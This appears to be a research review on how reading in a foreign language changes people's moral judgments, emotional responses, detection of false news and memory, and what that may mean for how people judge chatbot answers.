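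Counting how many experiments find an effect is a crude method, because small experiments often miss effects that exist. The 57 experiments also came from only a few research groups, so they are not 57 independent tests. But Costa and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided their students by proficiency. Using a foreign language raised the share willing to push by 32 percentage points among the less proficient students and by 20 among the more proficient.

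Studies that tested people's language skills, instead of asking people to rate themselves, disagree about what proficiency changes. In the Italian study, concern for rules was weakest among people with low scores in English or Venetian. In the Russian study, concern for rules did not clearly vary with test scores, but people with low scores cared less about outcomes. So the effect on dilemmas is probably weaker in very proficient speakers, but it is unclear why, and many of them still show it.

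Similarity between the languages might also matter. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues note that Swedish and Norwegian speakers showed no effect on the footbridge dilemma when they used each other's language. But Zhu and colleagues found almost the same average effect for languages from the same family (0.23) as for languages from different families (0.21).

### Crimes and everyday wrongs

*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes research by Geipel and colleagues (2015), Woumans and colleagues (2020), and Hu and Navarrete (2025) in which people tended to judge other people's acts as less wrong or less severe when they read about them in a foreign language. The acts ranged from jumping a queue or cleaning a toilet with the national flag to killing someone for selfish motives. Judging what someone else has done is much more common than having to decide whether to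 push a man in front of a train, and it is closer to the work of people who rate AI output for harm.

The differences in the study by Woumans and colleagues were modest. Zhu and colleagues list eight effect sizes from that study, all between 0.28 and 0.53. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.3 lowers the average by just under half a point. That would rarely change how someone sees a murder, but it could matter for a borderline case.

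A foreign language can make moral judgments more lenient or harsher. Hu and Navarrete found that participants using a foreign language judged black lies, which are selfish or harmful, as more acceptable, but white lies, which people tell out of kindness, as less acceptable. The difference between the two therefore became smaller. Measurements of brain activity point in a similar direction. According to AMU's *Moral judgments in a foreign language* (2026), a notice from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, the brains of bilinguals responded to moral violations in a foreign language as if the violations were less severe.

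These results look stronger than the average of 0.12 that Zhu and colleagues found for everyday judgments, partly because that average excludes the results from Woumans and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues classified the stories used in that work as dilemmas, and the results make up half of the eight estimates behind the effect of 0.27 for impersonal dilemmas with rating scales. That effect may therefore reflect how people judge crimes as much as what they would do in a dilemma.

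Another reason is that the largest experiments on everyday judgments found almost no effect. Two experiments by Costa and colleagues (2017), with 708 and 667 participants, found effects of 0.04 and 0.01. Most of the effects in the 2015 experiments by Geipel and colleagues were between 0.5 and 0.7, but each experiment had only 48 to 78 participants. When small studies find large effects and large studies find none, the small studies' estimates are often too high. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the large experiments examined how people weigh intentions against outcomes rather than how severe they judge a violation to be.

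Hu and colleagues (2026) report that in research by Geipel and colleagues, people rated acts such as consensual incest as less wrong in a foreign language and were much less confident in their ratings. The lower ratings could partly reflect doubt about how to answer rather than a firm belief that the acts are less wrong.

### Do people cheat more in a foreign language?

If moral rules matter less to people in a foreign language, people might break those rules more often when using one. Researchers have tested this by asking participants to roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but if a group reports far more high numbers than chance would produce, some members must have cheated.

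Studies conflict on whether people cheat less in a foreign language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments by Bereby-Meyer and colleagues (2020) in which native speakers of Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and English did cheat less. Alempaki and colleagues (2021) found no consistent difference among native speakers of Chinese and German who used English. Their participants judged cheating as more acceptable when they read about it in English, but this leniency did not reliably lead to more dishonest behaviour.

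Gai and Puntoni (2021) offer a possible explanation for the conflict. They found that the effect depended on what people thought cheating would show about them. People cheated more in a foreign language when cheating threatened to make them look bad, perhaps because they worried less about their image. They cheated less when cheating made them seem clever or resourceful. One guess is that participants in the first set of experiments thought of a false report as clever and those in the second had mixed views, which would reconcile the earlier results.

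## Is the cause weaker emotion, more thought or poorer understanding?

Misunderstanding the text doesn't explain most of these results, because the main experiments checked that participants had understood it or found patterns that confusion would not produce. Researchers have proposed four other explanations, which lead to different predictions about how people would respond to an AI.

The best-known explanation is that words carry less emotion in a foreign language, so frightening or disgusting ideas influence people's judgments less. Another is that a foreign language is harder to read, which prompts people to think more carefully. Under the overload explanation, which is nearly the opposite, reading takes so much effort that people have less attention left for the problem. Finally, social and moral norms may come to mind less easily in a foreign language because people learn most of them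 in their native one.

More than one of these could contribute. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper on moral dilemmas, suggests that using a foreign language may affect people's choices for several distinct reasons.

### Do foreign words carry less emotion?

Strong emotions make people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. Electrodes on the fingertips can therefore detect an emotional response without the person having to describe it. In *Psychophysiological Studies of Emotional Arousal to Bilingual Speakers' First and Second Languages* (Harris, 2003), 32 Turkish speakers who had learned English late rated words and phrases in both languages. Taboo words and childhood reprimands caused stronger skin responses in Turkish. The difference was largest for reprimands such as "Go to your room", which caused little response in English.

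*Emotion and lying in a non-native language* (2009) reports the same pattern in Turkish students who listened to emotional phrases. Limited vocabulary is an unlikely cause because, according to *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, participants in the original experiment knew the words in both languages and their familiarity with a word did not affect their skin response.

In *Emotionality differences between a native and foreign language*, Caldwell-Harris (2014) argues that phrases gain emotional force from the situations in which people learn and use them. A child hears "Shame on you!" from an angry parent, while a student may only read it in a textbook. If so, the emotional difference between a person's languages should depend on how they learned them.

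The evidence mostly supports this. Harris also tested 31 Spanish speakers and 35 Mandarin speakers who had learned English at different ages. People whose first language was also their best one responded more strongly in it, but those who had become better at English responded about equally in both. According to *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity*, people who learned a language through social contact often show no difference between their languages either. A chatbot's emotional language in English may therefore have less effect on someone who learned English at school than on someone who grew up using it with friends.

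People can't always tell which language affects them more. Some of the Mandarin speakers insisted that English was more emotional for them, although their skin responses were equally strong in both languages or stronger in Mandarin.

Other measures of emotion give less consistent results. Caldwell-Harris describes an experiment in which only in their native language did emotional content help people remember words, but several later studies did not reproduce this. In another experiment, taboo words interfered with a task equally in both languages, even though they caused stronger skin responses in the native one. *Using Mouse Tracking to Investigate Auditory Taboo Effects* found that taboo words had less effect on second-language speakers' errors and mouse movements, but not on their reaction times.

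Bilinguals also seem to use a foreign language to protect themselves from unpleasant feelings. An abstract on the University of Chicago's *All research* page describes four experiments with 1,083 bilinguals, who preferred a foreign language for talking about embarrassing topics. This preference was associated with expecting milder emotional and social consequences. A non-native English speaker with an embarrassing medical question might ask a chatbot in English for the same reason.

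### Does weaker emotion change people's judgments?

Weaker emotion can affect what people do as well as what they feel. Hayakawa and colleagues describe research by Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Klesse (2018) on products that many people find off-putting, such as recycled water and food made from insects. Participants using a foreign language found the products less disgusting, intended to consume more of them and did consume more.

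The medical experiment with Mandarin speakers provides similar evidence. *Language changes medical judgments and beliefs* (Hayakawa, Pan and Marian, 2021), a second paper from the project, reports that participants thought the illnesses would be less painful and distressing when they read about them in English. They also thought the illnesses would be easier to cure, which is a judgment about facts rather than feelings. Averaged over five questions about each illness, ratings were 60.7 out of 100 in Mandarin and 55.9 in English. Both papers report groups of 76 and 84 people, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

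An experiment can find both weaker emotion and different judgments without showing that one caused the other. Mediation analysis tests whether language affects judgments through its effect on emotion. If weaker distress made people more willing to push the man off the footbridge, for example, the difference between languages should shrink once the analysis accounts for distress.

*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* found no such mediation. Participants reported weaker emotions in the foreign language in both the footbridge and the switch dilemmas, but their choices changed only in the footbridge dilemma. This counts against Costa and colleagues' explanation that weaker emotion causes the change. Hu and colleagues describe further evidence against it from Miozzo and colleagues (2020), who found that regional languages such as Venetian also shift moral choices, even though people's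 emotional responses were as strong in Venetian as in Italian.

Weaker emotion does seem to explain some other judgments. In the experiment on nuclear power and nanotechnology, people's less negative feelings in English accounted for their lower ratings of risk. Those participants saw only the name of each hazard, whereas participants in the medical experiment saw a percentage, and English did not make harm seem less likely to them. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that feelings may influence people's estimates less when they are given a figure.

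Alternatively, a foreign language may hide emotional signals rather than weaken them. In *When Using The Native Language Leads To More Ethical Choices* (2021), Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn had Turkish students read three ethical dilemmas in Turkish and three in English while measuring their skin responses. Selfish statements caused stronger responses than ethical ones. In English, this difference was smaller and the students agreed more with selfish actions. But Hayakawa and colleagues report that the students' overall arousal was higher in English. The stress of using a foreign language may have masked the discomfort that normally discourages selfish choices.

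### Do norms come to mind less readily?

*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* proposes that people have less access to moral and social norms in a foreign language. In additional scenarios, language affected judgments when an action broke such a norm. Reduced access to norms could also explain the results for Venetian if people learn and apply some norms mainly in Italian, though the experiments did not test that.

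Research on attitudes to mental illness offers more direct evidence. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Chinese-English bilinguals who held more traditional Asian values were less likely to recommend treatment when they did the study in Chinese, but their values made no difference when they did it in English. Grant, one of the researchers, thinks English gave people distance from a stigma they had learned in their native language.

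The effect on recommendations was less consistent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presenting Information About Mental Health in a Second Language* reports that participants in one study were more likely to recommend a therapist when they read about the person's condition in English. In a second study, of 195 bilinguals in China, the language made no difference to their recommendations.

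Even where English changes people's views, they may be following English-speaking norms rather than finding Chinese ones harder to recall. In the medical project, participants using English were more willing to challenge doctors and accept experimental treatments, which fits the more individualistic norms of American culture. Hayakawa and colleagues point out that if native norms are simply harder to recall, the effect should weaken as people gain experience with English. If English instead brings its own norms to mind, the effect should be strongest in people with a lot of experience of both languages.

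### Do people think more carefully?

The idea that difficulty makes people think more carefully came partly from research in a single language. In one experiment, people did better on trick questions written in a hard-to-read font. Hu and colleagues note that later research did not reproduce this benefit with maths problems.

In *Using a foreign language does not make you think more*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2024) pooled data from earlier experiments with 1,515 participants to test whether using a foreign language makes people think more. They reasoned that if a foreign language makes problems seem harder and people respond with more effort, they should do better on a numeracy test. If it makes them more alert to conflicts between their intuitions, they should do better on the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball question. Using a foreign language improved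 neither score, and a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, supported this result.

People take longer to respond in a foreign language. In the second experiment by Hu and colleagues, participants took an average of 32 seconds to respond to a moral dilemma in Spanish and 20 in English. They took 12 seconds to reconsider it in Spanish and 9 in English. Much of the extra time may have gone into reading.

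In the first experiment, the odds that participants changed their answer were about twice as high in Spanish, so some of them probably reconsidered. But moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so changing an answer doesn't show that they reasoned better. This result and those on numeracy and cognitive reflection together suggest that people may spend more effort on a problem in a foreign language without solving it better.

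### Does reading leave less attention for the problem?

Some experiments have found that people reason worse in a foreign language. Białek describes three experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2020, in which people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the statements, because cats also need water and aren't flowers. People often accept such arguments because the conclusion is believable.

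Participants made more mistakes in a foreign language and were worse at noticing when they might be wrong. People are usually less confident when they wrongly accept a believable conclusion than when logic and belief agree and they answer correctly, which suggests that they partly sense the problem. This difference in confidence was smaller in the foreign language. As in this task, people checking a chatbot's answer need to notice when a plausible conclusion lacks support.

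Using a foreign language may also make it harder to say no. Hu, Suitner and Navarrete (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, asked 413 Italian speakers whether each of 100 personality traits described them. The list balanced traits such as "extroverted" with opposites such as "introverted", so agreeing with most of the traits suggests a tendency to say yes regardless of content.

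In the first experiment, language had no reliable effect on how often people accepted a trait, but a programming error prevented the researchers from excluding traits that participants didn't understand. In the other two, they counted only English words that participants said they knew, and the odds of accepting a trait were about 1.2 times as high in English as in Italian. If people accepted half the traits in Italian, they would accept about 54% in English.

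Rejecting a trait also took longer than accepting it, especially in English. In the third experiment, the difference was about 350 milliseconds in English and about 140 milliseconds in Italian, calculated from the published estimates. The researchers explain this with a theory that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it and need extra effort to reject it. That would make a chatbot's mistakes harder to reject in a foreign language, but describing one's own personality is very different from checking someone else's claim.

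Mental overload does not easily explain the results on moral dilemmas, though. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (Dias Costa, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies with more than 14,000 participants. Straining or limiting people's thinking, such as with a second task or a time limit, had no significant overall effect on whether they would sacrifice one person to save several.

### Do people misjudge when to think?

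Białek proposes that using a foreign language affects metacognition, or how people monitor and direct their own thinking. He suggests that intuitions are weaker in a foreign language and that people are less sensitive to signs of whether an intuition is right, so they spend their effort more randomly. This would help when the obvious answer is wrong, but would also lead people to ignore good hunches and overthink simple questions.

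He initially expected using a foreign language to improve metacognition, because he and his colleagues had found that it reduced people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. The experiments on logic changed his mind. He calls the new proposal a working hypothesis with limited support, mostly from his own research. One difficulty is that it implies people should do better in a foreign language on the cognitive reflection test, where the obvious answer is always wrong, but they do not.

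Hu and colleagues asked people how certain they had felt when they first answered each dilemma. In the first experiment, certainty was 0.37 points lower in Spanish on a seven-point scale. In the second, it was only 0.15 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. However, the people assigned to Spanish in that experiment rated their Spanish more highly than those assigned to English did, which may have hidden an effect. In both experiments, people who felt less certain spent longer reconsidering and were more likely to change their answer.

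People using a foreign language could feel less sure in general while becoming worse at telling which answers deserve doubt. This would reconcile their lower certainty with the finding that they are worse at noticing possible mistakes. Someone using a chatbot might then double-check a correct answer and accept a wrong one.

### Is the effect a sign of reduced ability?

Dias Costa argues that using a foreign language makes people less capable of moral thought, not more rational. She starts from the finding that it can weaken concern for both rules and outcomes. Dilemmas such as the footbridge provoke a particularly strong reluctance to cause harm, so if both concerns shrink by the same proportion, that reluctance falls by more than the concern for outcomes.

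Suppose a man's reluctance to push has a strength of 8 and his wish to save the five has a strength of 6. If using a foreign language halves both, they fall to 4 and 3. His reluctance is still stronger, but by 1 instead of 2, so a smaller additional influence could change his mind. In a large group, more people would choose to push, even though nobody cares more about saving lives.

Dias Costa adds that some moral reasons are harder to express than others. Explaining why it is wrong to use a person as a means to save others takes much more vocabulary than saying that five lives are more than one, and people who can't put the first reason into words may give it up. She also argues that emotions can provide information about what matters morally, so feeling less does not necessarily improve a decision.

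Her paper is theoretical and reports no new data. Most dilemma experiments ask only for a yes-or-no answer or a rating, so they can't show whether people's reasons become thinner. To find out, she proposes scoring people's explanations as well as their choices. She predicts that explanations will be thinner when reading takes more effort, even among people who make the same choice. She also expects a distracting task in the native language to have a similar effect. If she is right, multilingual reviewers of AI output could agree on a rating in a foreign language but give poorer reasons for it.

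### What would each explanation predict for AI?

None of these experiments tested AI output, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the explanations. Each prediction compares a foreign language with a native one and assumes that the reader understands the text.

| Explanation | Emotional appeal | Dense factual argument | Fluent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words carry less emotion | Less persuasive | Little change | Little change, unless the answer relies on emotion |
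| Difficulty prompts more thought | Less persuasive if the reasoning is weak | Strong arguments persuade more, weak ones less | People catch more mistakes |
| Reading leaves less attention | Possibly more persuasive, if people rely on gut feeling | People follow less of it and may judge it by its length or tone | People catch fewer mistakes |
| Norms come to mind less readily | Less persuasive if it relies on guilt, shame or duty | Little change | Little change, unless the answer recommends breaking a norm |

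An experiment with fluent wrong answers would be a good way to distinguish more thought from overload, because the two explanations predict opposite results. So far, the tests of logic and the personality questions support overload, while the evidence for weaker emotion is strongest for disgust, fear and reprimands. Overload and weaker emotion could both affect the same reader. Besides being less frightened in English, the woman in Izmir might be less likely to notice if the chatbot wrongly told her that she could safely stop her drug.

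## Are people better or worse at spotting false claims in a foreign language?

Researchers have used news, repeated statements and misleading accounts of a crime to test whether people catch more or fewer false claims in a foreign language. None of these experiments examined how language affects people's judgments of AI-written text, so applying the results to chatbots is an inference.

### Measuring discernment

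Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), for example, calculates it as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose the woman in Izmir rates 20 claims about osteoporosis drugs in Turkish, half of them false, and 20 similar claims in English. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways her English ratings might differ from her Turkish ones.

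| | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| English: believes everything less | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| English: tells true from false better | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| English: tells true from false worse | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

If she believes everything less in English, her rating of false claims falls to 2.0, just as it would if she had become better at spotting them. But she also believes true claims less, and might ignore a correct warning about stopping her drug. Researchers who ask only about false claims can't tell whether she has become better at spotting them or more doubtful of everything.

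People often become more or less willing to believe claims in general, whether true or false. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that people were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics (*d* = 0.78), but found no evidence that this affected their ability to tell true from false. Familiarity can make people more trusting instead. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) found that South Africans were better than other participants at recognising true news about their country but worse at spotting fake news that GPT-4o had written about it, because they trusted the articles more. That experiment used AI-written text, but it compared nationalities rather than languages.

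When people simply accept or reject each claim, researchers often use signal detection theory, a method that estimates two things separately. Sensitivity is how well someone tells true from false, and response bias is how ready they are to accept claims in general. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, make the case for using it in this field. Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, applied it to people's judgments of claims about the war in Ukraine. The usual formula for sensitivity is:

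*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

Here, *z* converts a share into the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A man who accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a *d′* of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If he becomes more suspicious and accepts 50% and 16%, his *d′* is 0 − (−1), which is still 1. The gap between the percentages has shrunk from 38 points to 34, but he is just as good at telling true claims from false ones.

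### News in a foreign language

The strongest evidence that people do worse in a foreign language comes from Muda, Pennycook and colleagues (2023), in *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language*. Across two preregistered experiments, 570 proficient bilinguals judged true and false headlines in both their languages. In both experiments, false headlines seemed more believable in the foreign language. True headlines seemed less believable in the foreign language in the first experiment, which used international news, and equally believable in both languages in the second, which used more local news.

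A signal detection analysis confirmed that participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones in a foreign language, and that a change in how readily they accepted headlines did not explain the result. If they had just been more trusting, they would have believed true headlines more as well.

Weaker emotion does not seem to explain the result either. If it did, the effect should have depended on how arousing people found the news, but there was no sign of this in the first experiment. More reflective people are generally better at telling true news from false, as Białek notes, but the effect of language also did not depend on how well people did on tests of cognitive reflection, such as the bat-and-ball question.

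When people judge false claims, their knowledge of the news may matter more than how they think. *First-generation immigrants' and sojourners' believability evaluation of disinformation* found that immigrants to the United States who rated their English more highly, had lived there longer and followed more American news tended to know more about current events. Those who knew more believed less disinformation. These are correlations, so they don't show that better English made anyone harder to fool.

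*Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does* (Fernández-López and Perea, 2020), a Spanish study, reached a different conclusion than Muda and colleagues did. University students read fake news stories in their native language or a foreign one. Bayesian analyses of two experiments supported the conclusion that language had no effect on how credible the stories seemed. In the second experiment, stories that provoked stronger negative emotions seemed more credible, regardless of language.

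Muda and colleagues used headlines, which readers must judge mostly by what they already know, while the Spanish students read stories. Stories offer more detail to judge, and this may matter more than the language, though this is a guess. The Spanish study also included no true stories, so it could not measure discernment. Its result still conflicts with the finding that false news is more believable in a foreign language.

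Low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting an effect that exists, may explain part of the conflict. A Bayesian analysis can favour no effect over a large one when the true effect is small. A Dutch student thesis, *The foreign language effect on the credibility of fake news messages* (2022), also found no effect of language, but it divided only 111 respondents by language and by whether the news was factual or fake, so about 28 people would have read fake news in each language. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.75 standard deviations, and little chance of detecting a small one.

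Each of Muda and colleagues' experiments had about ten times as many people as each of those groups in the thesis. They also compared each person's judgments across the two languages, which removes many of the differences between people. Their result therefore deserves more weight than the null findings, at least for headlines. But both experiments came from the same research group, and the size of the effect may vary with the topic and the pair of languages.

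### Language as a source cue

*How Language Shapes Belief in Misinformation* (Erlich, Aslett and colleagues, 2025) found that the language people read in affected whether they believed misinformation, whether or not they preferred that language. The experiment took place in Ukraine between May and July 2024 with 1,897 participants, of whom 1,116 preferred Ukrainian and 781 preferred Russian. Most Ukrainians read both languages well, so neither is a foreign language in the usual sense of this research.

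Each week for ten weeks, the researchers chose five popular news articles within a day of publication. Three professional fact-checkers assessed each article. They judged 37 of the 50 true and ten false or misleading, and could not decide on three. Participants read the articles two to four days after publication. Each participant rated five articles from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"), and the researchers randomly assigned each article to appear in Ukrainian or Russian.

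On average, reading a false story in the less-preferred language lowered belief by only 0.04 points, which could easily be due to chance. But this average combines two opposite effects. People who preferred Ukrainian believed false stories 0.18 points less when they read them in Russian, while people who preferred Russian believed them 0.15 points more when they read them in Ukrainian. Both groups therefore found false stories more believable in Ukrainian.

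These effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the second is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.01 to 0.29. The difference between the two groups is much clearer (0.33 points, with a standard error of 0.08).

Proficiency can't easily explain this result. If reading in a weaker language made people more doubtful, both groups should have believed less of what they read in their less-preferred language, and if it made them easier to fool, both should have believed more. Most participants probably didn't have a much weaker language. In the study's registered plan, Aslett et al. report that 86% of 230 Ukrainians in a pilot rated their reading as equally good in both languages.

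Erlich and colleagues suggest that readers took a story's language as a clue to its source. Russian may have made a story look like Kremlin propaganda, while Ukrainian may have made it look like reliable reporting, even to people who preferred Russian. The evidence for this is indirect. The drop in belief was clear among Ukrainian-preferring participants with strongly anti-Russian views, as the researchers expected, but too few participants were pro-Russian for a good comparison. The researchers also expected Russian-preferring participants who distrusted the government to be more doubtful of stories in Ukrainian, but found no support for this.

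The cue did not help people tell true from false. Those who preferred Ukrainian believed both true and false stories less in Russian, by about the same amount, so their discernment hardly changed. Among those who preferred Russian, reading in Ukrainian raised belief in false stories but not in true ones. Their discernment fell by 0.15 points in the main analysis, but did not fall reliably in other analyses.

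The study also tested Facebook's published list of tips for spotting false news. Reading the tips lowered belief in false stories by 0.12 points, but lowered belief in true stories by about as much. An experiment with only false stories would have made the tips seem effective.

The exact numbers might not hold for other news, because there were only ten false articles, all from a few weeks of a war. Language could be a weaker cue where it has less to do with politics, or it could have the opposite effect. Aslett et al. point out that Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia lost trust in news in the majority languages after the 2014 crisis in Ukraine. They also cite Dragojlovic (2015), who found that new information from a foreign source persuades people more when they view that source positively.

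Language can also be a cue outside wartime. In the Hong Kong study mentioned earlier, trust in English made people more inclined to get vaccinated. *How Good Are You at Spotting Fake News* (2024) had students of English translation judge real and fake news in Turkish and English, and found that the language affected how credible they thought its sources were.

A chatbot's answers come from the same system in every language, so readers should learn nothing about the source from the language, but they may still react to it. If the woman in Izmir associates English with medical research, she might trust the chatbot's English answer more than its Turkish one. That would help her if the English answer were more accurate, but it could also lead her to believe a wrong one. Someone who distrusts English-language media might trust the English answer less.

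### Repeated claims

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have come across it before, even if it is false. De keersmaecker, Unkelbach and Roets (2024), in *Truth-by-repetition across languages*, tested this in five experiments with 1,344 people in Belgium, Spain, the United States and Mexico. Repetition increased belief as much in a non-native language as in a native one. The effect was equally strong when the language changed between repetitions, so people seem to remember the idea and not only the words.

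Nadarevic, Plier and colleagues (2018), in *Foreign language reduces the longevity of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested Hungarian and German speakers who used English as a foreign language. They also found that repetition had the same effect on belief in both languages when people saw the statements again in the same session. But when the German speakers saw the statements again after two weeks, repetition had less effect in English than in German. The researchers think people forget statements faster in a foreign language. If so, people resist repeated false claims because they remember them less well, and repetition would also do less to make true claims believable.

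If a chatbot repeated a false claim several times in one conversation, the repetition would probably increase users' belief in it as much in English as in Turkish. Someone who had already read the claim in Turkish on a website might also find it more convincing when the chatbot made it in English.

### False memories

Research on memory seems to contradict the headline experiments. In *Foreign Language Reduces False Memories by Increasing Memory Monitoring* (Grant, Pan and colleagues, 2023), 120 native Mandarin speakers watched two silent film clips of crimes, each about nine and a half minutes long. They then heard an account of each clip, one in Mandarin and the other in English. Each account included some false details, such as two suits of armour behind the guards when the clip showed two Greek statues.

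Finally, participants answered questions in the language of the account about what they had seen in the clips. Some questions suggested a false detail that participants had heard in the account. Others suggested a false detail where the account had been vague, such as by mentioning only "two large objects". The rest included details that the account had described correctly. The table shows how often participants said they remembered seeing the suggested detail.

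| What the account had said | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| The false detail | 60% | 52% |
| Something vague | 43% | 56% |
| The correct detail | 75% | 67% |

Researchers measure the influence of misinformation by comparing the first two rows. Hearing a false detail in Mandarin made people 17 percentage points more likely to remember it, while hearing one in English made them 4 points less likely. Grant says in *Using a foreign language can reduce false memories, study shows* (UChicago News) that people were more likely to catch misleading information in their foreign language.

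The table is less encouraging, though, because most of the change comes from the vague accounts, after which people accepted more false details in English than in Mandarin. Averaged over the first two rows, they accepted about the same number of false details in both languages. One possible reason is that people tend to say yes more often in a foreign language, as Hu, Suitner and Navarrete found with personality traits.

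Participants also accepted fewer correct details in English. The gap in acceptance between correct details and the false ones they had heard was 15 points in both languages. The comparison is rough because the questions were about different details, but it suggests that people gave the English account less weight whether it was right or wrong, rather than being better at telling the two apart.

Grant and colleagues also suggest that when the account was in English, people relied less on it and more on their own memory of the clip. They acknowledge that the Mandarin account may instead have been more vivid and overwritten people's memory of what they had seen. A source cue is an unlikely explanation, because participants rated the speakers as equally trustworthy in both languages. Participants' memory for details that neither account mentioned was also similar in both languages (62% and 63%).

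In a separate experiment, another 120 Mandarin speakers listened to lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". People often recall hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. Participants wrote down the words they remembered in one column and any others that came to mind in a second column.

Participants wrongly remembered the missing word about equally often in English and Mandarin (16% and 17% of lists). But it came to mind more often in English, possibly because the lists were based on English word associations. When it came to mind, participants correctly rejected it 58% of the time in English and 45% in Mandarin. They were no more likely in English to reject words they had heard, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the difference. This is better evidence than the crime experiment that people check their memories more carefully in a foreign language, though participants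 also recalled fewer of the real words in English (48% against 58%).

*False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages* (Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo, 2021) found that people were misled equally in their native language and a foreign one. In the study, 56 native Russian speakers watched a one-minute video of a car robbery, then read two accounts of it, one in Russian and one in English, each with five false details. Participants accepted 32% of the false details they had read, compared with 21% of false details that neither account mentioned.

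The study was smaller than the one by Grant and colleagues, and it tested memory in the participants' native language, Russian. If people check their memories more carefully when answering in a foreign language, this test would not show it. Participants with high scores on an English proficiency test accepted almost twice as many false details from the English account as those with intermediate scores, perhaps because they took in more of it.

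Earlier eyewitness studies had mixed results. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo report that Shaw and colleagues (1997) found no significant difference between languages, while Calvillo and Mills (2020) found that people were easier to mislead in their less proficient language. They criticise the 2020 study for measuring proficiency with self-ratings and a picture-naming task, neither of which shows how well someone understands a whole text.

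### Why might memory improve while news judgment gets worse?

Participants in the crime experiment were asked about events they had seen in clips without speech, so giving the written account less weight protected them from its false details. Ignoring a headline, by contrast, doesn't help a reader tell whether it is true. They have to compare it with what they know about the world and notice that something doesn't fit, which may be harder when reading takes more effort.

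Białek, who also worked on the headline experiments, proposes that people are less sensitive in a foreign language to signs of whether an intuition is right. This could connect the false-memory and headline results. In the memory task, a word like "sleep" feels familiar, and doubting that feeling leads to the correct answer. With a false headline, the useful intuition may be that it sounds wrong. Someone who pays less attention to such feelings would avoid some false memories but believe more false news. This is speculative, since no experiment here gave the same people both tasks.

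Checking a chatbot's claims can resemble either task. A manager who asks for a summary of a meeting she attended can compare it with her own memory, and using a foreign language might make her less likely to adopt the chatbot's version of events. A patient who asks about an unfamiliar drug has no memory to check the answer against, so his task is closer to judging headlines, where people did worse in their foreign language.

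### Grammatical illusions

*Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* (Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard, 2021) tested people on grammatical illusions, although its title suggests that knowing two languages protects people from manipulation. Grammatical illusions are sentences that sound fine but make no sense, such as "More people have been to London than I have". This example starts to compare numbers of people and then switches to how often someone has travelled.

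The researchers asked 138 Greek speakers living abroad who used another language, and 138 monolinguals in Greece, to judge such sentences. The bilinguals correctly rejected 56% of them and the monolinguals 39%, though the bilinguals took longer over every kind of sentence. Both groups read only their native Greek, and nobody tried to change their beliefs or behaviour. Bilinguals who notice a nonsensical sentence in Greek may still believe a fluent false claim in their other language.

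## Does a chatbot seem more human or more competent in a foreign language?

A few studies have compared how people experience conversations with an AI in different languages. They measured people's impressions of the chatbot, such as how human or intelligent it seemed, or how much people used it. None tested whether people came to believe what the chatbot told them.

### Presence, closeness and intelligence

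*Beyond Words* (Saile and Hüttl-Maack, 2026) reports three experiments on customer service chatbots. People felt more social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something, when they communicated in a foreign language they had learned than in their native one. The size of the effect depended on how humanlike the chatbot was. Using the foreign language also made people more satisfied and more willing to interact with the chatbot.

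Saile and Hüttl-Maack suggest that memory, which may be structured differently for each language, may explain why a chatbot seems more like a person in a foreign language. If words carry less emotion in a foreign language, that alone might be expected to make a chatbot seem less like a person.

Interviews with Turkish speakers produced different results. In *When AI feels more human* (Armagan-Bogatekin, 2026), 33 adults who spoke English as a foreign language chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes in each language. They asked in Turkish how to manage stress about a deadline, and in English how to stay motivated at work or school. Research assistants then interviewed them for 30 to 45 minutes, and the research team counted how often participants mentioned various themes.

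Participants described feeling emotionally connected to ChatGPT 119 times when talking about Turkish and 29 times when talking about English. They mentioned intelligence and efficiency 46 times for Turkish and 159 times for English. These are counts of remarks rather than people, so a few talkative participants could account for much of the difference.

A single word could make ChatGPT feel close or distant. One participant felt warmth when ChatGPT wrote "Allah" in Turkish and did not expect to feel it from "God" in English. But another participant found ChatGPT more sincere in English. When asked to talk like a friend, it used slang such as "gotcha" in English but stayed stiff in Turkish.

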